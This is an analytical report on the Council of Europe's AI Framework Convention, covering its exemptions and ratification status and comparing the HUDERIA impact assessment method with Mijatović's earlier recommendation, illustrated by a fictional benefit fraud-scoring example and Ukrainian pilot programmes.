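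This falls well short of CAHAI's proposal, and also short of what Mijatović wanted. In 2023 she criticised states for leaving most assessments to companies as voluntary exercises, and argued that data protection law could not deal with every human rights abuse by business. Under the treaty, a party cannot use its declaration to escape other human rights obligations, and it must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. It may also change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that chose the looser option to develop their approach, but the treaty does not require them to.

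### National security, defence and research

CAHAI left open whether the treaty should cover national security. The negotiators decided that a party "shall not be required" to apply it to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out. Such activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. In Europe, for example, secret surveillance that uses AI must still satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. A state can leave out only the treaty's additional safeguards, such as risk assessment, documentation and supervision.

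The treaty still covers ordinary police work, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when they serve a civilian purpose. But policing falls outside the treaty once national security interests are at stake, and the treaty does not define national security. The government that wants to use a system will usually be the first to decide whether those interests are at stake. In 2023, Mijatović asked for legal frameworks covering every AI system that can interfere with human rights, whatever the sector. She also cited the continued use of highly intrusive spyware, which governments commonly justify on security grounds, as an example of governments responding too slowly.

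The treaty does not cover national defence at all. This was hardly a concession, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence from the organisation's work, and CAHAI had already accepted that limit.

The exemption for research is narrower, covering research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, the system should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design. Mijatović had warned that harm can begin earlier, when developers collect data and build models. In 2022, for instance, the British data protection authority fined a facial recognition company £7.5 million for using images of people in the UK. It is unclear whether collecting such images for an unreleased system would count as an activity similar to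 testing.

### Did flexibility bring in more states?

In early 2024 civil society groups publicly urged the negotiators to cover companies in full and to reject a broad exemption for national security. In March the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the draft was so general that states would apply it differently. This is a serious objection to a treaty meant to set a common standard, because two states can both comply while a company faces binding duties in one and a voluntary code in the other.

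The drafters defended this freedom by arguing that legal systems differ and AI has an extremely wide range of uses. They also wanted as many states as possible to join, so they allowed a special reservation for federal states where regional governments control the relevant laws. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's Secretary General, called the treaty "a strong and balanced text" when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (De La Feld, 2024, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*).

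The signatures give this defence some support. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, and five of the eleven outside states that negotiated (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Some of those five might not have signed a treaty with strict duties for companies, but there is no way to test this. The other six had not signed by October 2026, despite the treaty's flexibility. More importantly, none of the states that signed had ratified it by then.

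Few signatories have so far declared how they will deal with private actors. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU made a similar commitment when it ratified. Ukraine chose the looser option, "other appropriate measures". The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare, so the choices of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are still unknown.

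### One ratification so far

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act and other relevant EU law, so companies operating in the EU should notice little change.

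The Dutch Treaty Database listed no further ratifications as of October. Nobody had ratified the treaty in 2025, so some websites are wrong to say that it entered into force that year. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It will then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of these ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

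## From human rights impact assessment to HUDERIA

Step 1 of Mijatović's recommendation set out a procedure for human rights impact assessment with fixed consequences. If the assessment found serious enough problems, the authority had to stop. Governments kept most of this in the 2020 Recommendation. HUDERIA explains in far more detail how to carry out an assessment but leaves nearly every decision to whoever is using it.

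### What step 1 required

Mijatović wanted each state to pass a law obliging public authorities to assess the human rights impact of their AI systems, much as many of them already assess new regulations or the processing of personal data. An authority would proceed as follows:

1. It assesses the system itself, before buying or developing it. It also assesses systems already in use.
2. An independent oversight body, or an outside researcher or auditor with relevant expertise, reviews the system.
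3. If either check reveals a real risk of a violation, the authority sets out how it will prevent or reduce that risk. If the system is already running, the authority suspends it until the measures are in place.
4. If the authority cannot meaningfully reduce the risk, it does not use the system.
5. It publishes the assessment, including the outside reviewer's findings.
6. It repeats the assessment at each new phase of the system's life.

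The assessment had to cover the algorithm and the people around the system, including how officials collect the data and interpret the results. A reasonably accurate fraud score can still do harm if caseworkers treat it as proof.

An authority that has already paid for a system has an obvious reason to judge its risks too small to count as real, which is presumably why Mijatović wanted an external review as well. Step 1 also has no threshold to exempt trivial systems, so, read literally, it would require a town hall to get an external review of its spam filter.

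### How later texts loosened the duty

The 2020 Recommendation comes closest to step 1. Governments recommended assessments before procurement, during development, at regular milestones and throughout deployment. They also wanted the public to have access to assessments that states carry out or commission, but limited independent expert review to high-risk systems. Judging by the successive drafts, Mijatović's most likely contribution was to the rules on stopping or abandoning a system.

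In the feasibility study, CAHAI treated impact assessment as one of several practical ways to check compliance, along with certification, audits and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. Paragraph 169 credits the 2020 Recommendation and the Council of Europe's data protection guidelines, not the Commissioner, although the study shares wording on procurement with step 1 of "Unboxing AI". Her ideas on assessment could therefore have reached CAHAI through the 2020 Recommendation.

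In December 2021, CAHAI proposed that the treaty contain a basic duty to carry out assessments and that a separate, non-binding model explain how to do them. Every system would get an initial review, but only those with clear signs of risk would need a full assessment. This avoids requiring a full assessment for a spam filter, but it also gives whoever does the initial review the power to end the process early.

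CAHAI's policy group had asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn its outline into a detailed proposal. The institute's 2021 framework had four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, an impact assessment and an "assurance case", which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a team has met its goals. HUDERIA has close equivalents of the first three, but it ends with a mitigation plan instead of an assurance case, which would have given outsiders more to check.

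Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of context, severity and probability, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. The duties to consider the views of affected people and to require testing before first use apply only "where appropriate". The article does not require external review, publication or the suspension of a risky system, though a state can add all three in its own law.

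### The status of HUDERIA

In January 2023 CAI examined a first draft of the methodology and settled on three tiers, according to *Introducing the HUDERIA* by Pak (2024), a legal adviser to the committee. The treaty would contain the general obligation, a non-binding methodology would give guidance, and a more concrete model, also non-binding, would help people apply it.

CAI adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The model followed on 5 November 2025, but so far covers only the first stage of an assessment. The ministers' deputies "took note" of the model on 25 February 2026, according to the official decision (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). The Council of Europe's published edition, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), and its web page, *HUDERIA*, both describe this as approval, although taking note normally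 implies less support for the content than approval does.

Some governments seem to have worried that the guidance would become an obligation. When CAI discussed how to put the model into practice, delegations recalled its "non-binding and inspirational character", according to the Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Meeting* (2025). The Committee of Ministers had asked for a methodology "to support the implementation" of the treaty, but the model's preface now states that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention".

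Pak listed "Unboxing AI" among about two dozen groups of sources for HUDERIA. The others include the 2020 Recommendation, a toolbox from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, existing assessment procedures in Canada and Singapore, and Microsoft's internal standard. The treaty's explanatory report, by contrast, does not acknowledge Mijatović's text. It is hard to tell what HUDERIA drew from it, and the 2026 edition does not mention her. HUDERIA's way of grading harm did not require her text, because the Council of Europe traces its concept of severity to the treaty, the UN human rights office and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

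### How an assessment works

Context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, normally comes first. A team with technical and non-technical members sets out what the system is for, what data it uses, how much humans intervene and whom it may affect. The team then looks for risk factors in the setting where people will use the system, in its design and development, and in its planned deployment. A risk factor is a condition that makes harm more likely without necessarily causing it, such as a history of discrimination in the data. The model lists 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, and a second list matches them with sectors such as policing and healthcare.

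COBRA ends with triage. The team can skip the remaining stages if harm is unlikely or insignificant, or if it decides not to go ahead because the system is incompatible with human rights. To judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the team considers HUDERIA's "zero questions", such as whether existing technology would solve the problem better, whether the available data are good enough, and whether the effects would be fair across groups.

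Stakeholder engagement is optional. A team that chooses to do it identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the system. Its members then reflect on their "positionality", meaning how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice. Well-paid software engineers, for instance, may not realise how a three-week delay in a benefit payment affects a family without savings. Finally, the team sets objectives, chooses a consultation method and carries it out.

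In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines how each harm could occur and assesses its probability and severity. Severity combines three variables, which are scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), and reversibility (how far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort).

HUDERIA has no fixed grades or formula for combining these variables. A team may use numbers, a risk matrix or plain rules. The Council of Europe suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and slighter harm to many and, for democracy and the rule of law, wide and lasting effects. In July 2024 Pak presented a "risk calibration mechanism" as part of COBRA, but the adopted version only suggests that users consider establishing one. This freedom makes HUDERIA easier to fit into different legal systems, but it also means that two authorities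 could assess the same product, follow the guidance correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

The mitigation plan ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation and, as a last resort, compensating them. It also names who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, tells people how they can seek a remedy. The team then keeps reviewing its assessment until the organisation retires the system. HUDERIA does not set a timetable for these reviews, but new data, a change in the law or a new form of misuse can each prompt one.

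### Example: scoring benefit claims for fraud

In a fictional example, a city wants to buy a system that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. The city handles 60,000 claims a year, each from a different person. It would send the 3,000 with the highest scores to investigators, who can withhold payment while they look into a claim. In a test on a year of past claims, 600 of the 3,000 highest-scoring claims are fraudulent, and the system misses another 300 fraudulent claims. The supplier refuses to disclose which variables affect the score.

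The system has classified 95.5% of claims correctly, but four out of five people it flags are honest. One of COBRA's questions covers this problem by asking whether a team has looked at measures other than accuracy and considered whom the errors affect. Of the 2,400 honest people flagged, 900 belong to a migrant community that makes 6,000 claims. In HUDERIA, a group's "level of exposure" is the proportion of its members that a system harms. It is 15% for this community and just under 3% for everyone else.

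Several other COBRA questions closely match this case. One is about people who may be disproportionately affected, and its example is a risk-assessment tool for access to social benefits. Another is about how many people are affected. The Council of Europe gives 10,000 job applicants a year as an example of moderate reach and 1.2 million insurance policy holders as an example of large reach, so the city has to decide where 60,000 belongs. The team must also consider alternatives to AI, such as random checks, and whether staff will rely so heavily on the score that human oversight becomes "illusory".

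The city finds serious potential impacts and continues to the full assessment. It might record the following for the harm of wrongly stopped payments:

| Variable | What the team considers | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Who could suffer most, and how badly? | Very serious for families without savings, who could lose their homes |
| Scope | How many people, for how long, and which groups are more exposed? | 2,400 people a year; exposure in the migrant community is about five times as high |
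| Reversibility | How much effort would it take to restore people's earlier situation? | Back payments are simple; undoing an eviction is not |
| Probability | How likely is the harm, judging by data and experience? | Very likely, given the test results |

The city chose the labels "very serious" and "very likely" itself. To reduce the harm, it could keep paying claimants until an investigator finds evidence of fraud, and plan back payments and compensation for mistakes. But the migrant community would still face far more investigations, and the city could not find out why while the supplier kept the variables secret.

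Step 1 would probably rule out the purchase. Mijatović did not want authorities to buy from suppliers whose secrecy prevents a proper assessment, and the gap between the groups looks like a real risk of discrimination that the city does not know how to reduce. Under HUDERIA, opacity and unequal effects are concerns, but the city may weigh them against the expected savings. It could still reject the system as incompatible with human rights.

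| Issue | Step 1 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| External review | An outsider must review the system | The city should consider using outside experts, depending on the risk factors |
| Publication | The city must publish the assessment and the reviewer's findings | The city may publish its findings and plans where appropriate |
| Suspension | The city must suspend a deployed system that poses a real risk until safeguards are in place | No specific duty; a later review may lead the city to stop |
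| Risk that the city cannot reduce | No use | The city weighs benefits and risks, and judges whether use is compatible with human rights |
| Legal force | Not binding, but calls for a national law that would be | Not binding, and does not call for such a law |

Neither text would bind the city by itself. The city's duties would come from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which could make the system unlawful whatever the assessment found. The main difference is that states following Mijatović's advice would have created another duty that a court or oversight body could enforce.

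HUDERIA is more useful than step 1 of "Unboxing AI" to the person doing the assessment. An official reading step 1 would learn that the city must assess the system, but not much about how to compare a few evictions with many delayed payments. HUDERIA is also written for both companies and authorities, and covers harm to democracy and the rule of law. A state could combine the two by making assessment, external review and publication compulsory and recommending HUDERIA as the method.

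### What the pilots tested

The first trials took place in June and early July 2024, before CAI had adopted the methodology. Seven states volunteered, and five of them submitted a specific AI system for a test run. Pak presented the programme just as the trials were ending and gave no results.

*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes a longer pilot that Ukraine ran in 2024 and 2025. The country's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened the pilot with a webinar in September 2024 and gave each participating company a mentor with a legal focus. The products included video analytics, a career planning tool, a fitness app, software that fills in doctors' reports, and assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma.

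The participants asked for basic training in human rights and for help checking compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time. They also wanted more concrete examples for judging how severe a risk is for different groups. This difficulty was predictable, since the method has no fixed grades. The model adopted in November 2025 gives some examples, including ones on the number of people affected. More detailed material on identifying and consulting stakeholders was due in 2026 from CDNET, the committee that took over CAI's work on HUDERIA.

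Leslie and Klymchuk consider the pilot a success, but they are not independent evaluators. Leslie works at Queen Mary University of London, whose researchers helped develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises Ukraine's deputy minister responsible for European integration and AI policy. They do not report how many risks the companies found or which products changed as a result. The pilot tested how companies assess their own products, so it provides limited evidence of how well HUDERIA would work for a public authority buying from a supplier.

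Other activities have been closer to training. About 90 people, including officials from justice ministries and data protection authorities, attended the HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025. That September, participants in a Bucharest workshop applied the method to a cybercrime scenario. At a meeting in February 2026, experts discussed an online tool and how to handle complaints, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*.

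In August 2025 Ukraine made HUDERIA available in its sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups. Fifteen companies from more than 80 applications completed testing in the sandbox's first year, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026). HUDERIA is only one of the legal checks on offer, and the ministry does not state how many companies chose it. Another project, the Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups*, is to produce simpler assessment tools, document templates and an AI prototype to help with evaluations.

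*Free audit and consultations for innovative startups*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, explains that the sandbox discloses test data and identified risks only to the company concerned. Without this confidentiality, start-ups might not take part. But an authority that later wants to buy a tested product would have to ask the company for the results, and people affected by the product might never see them.
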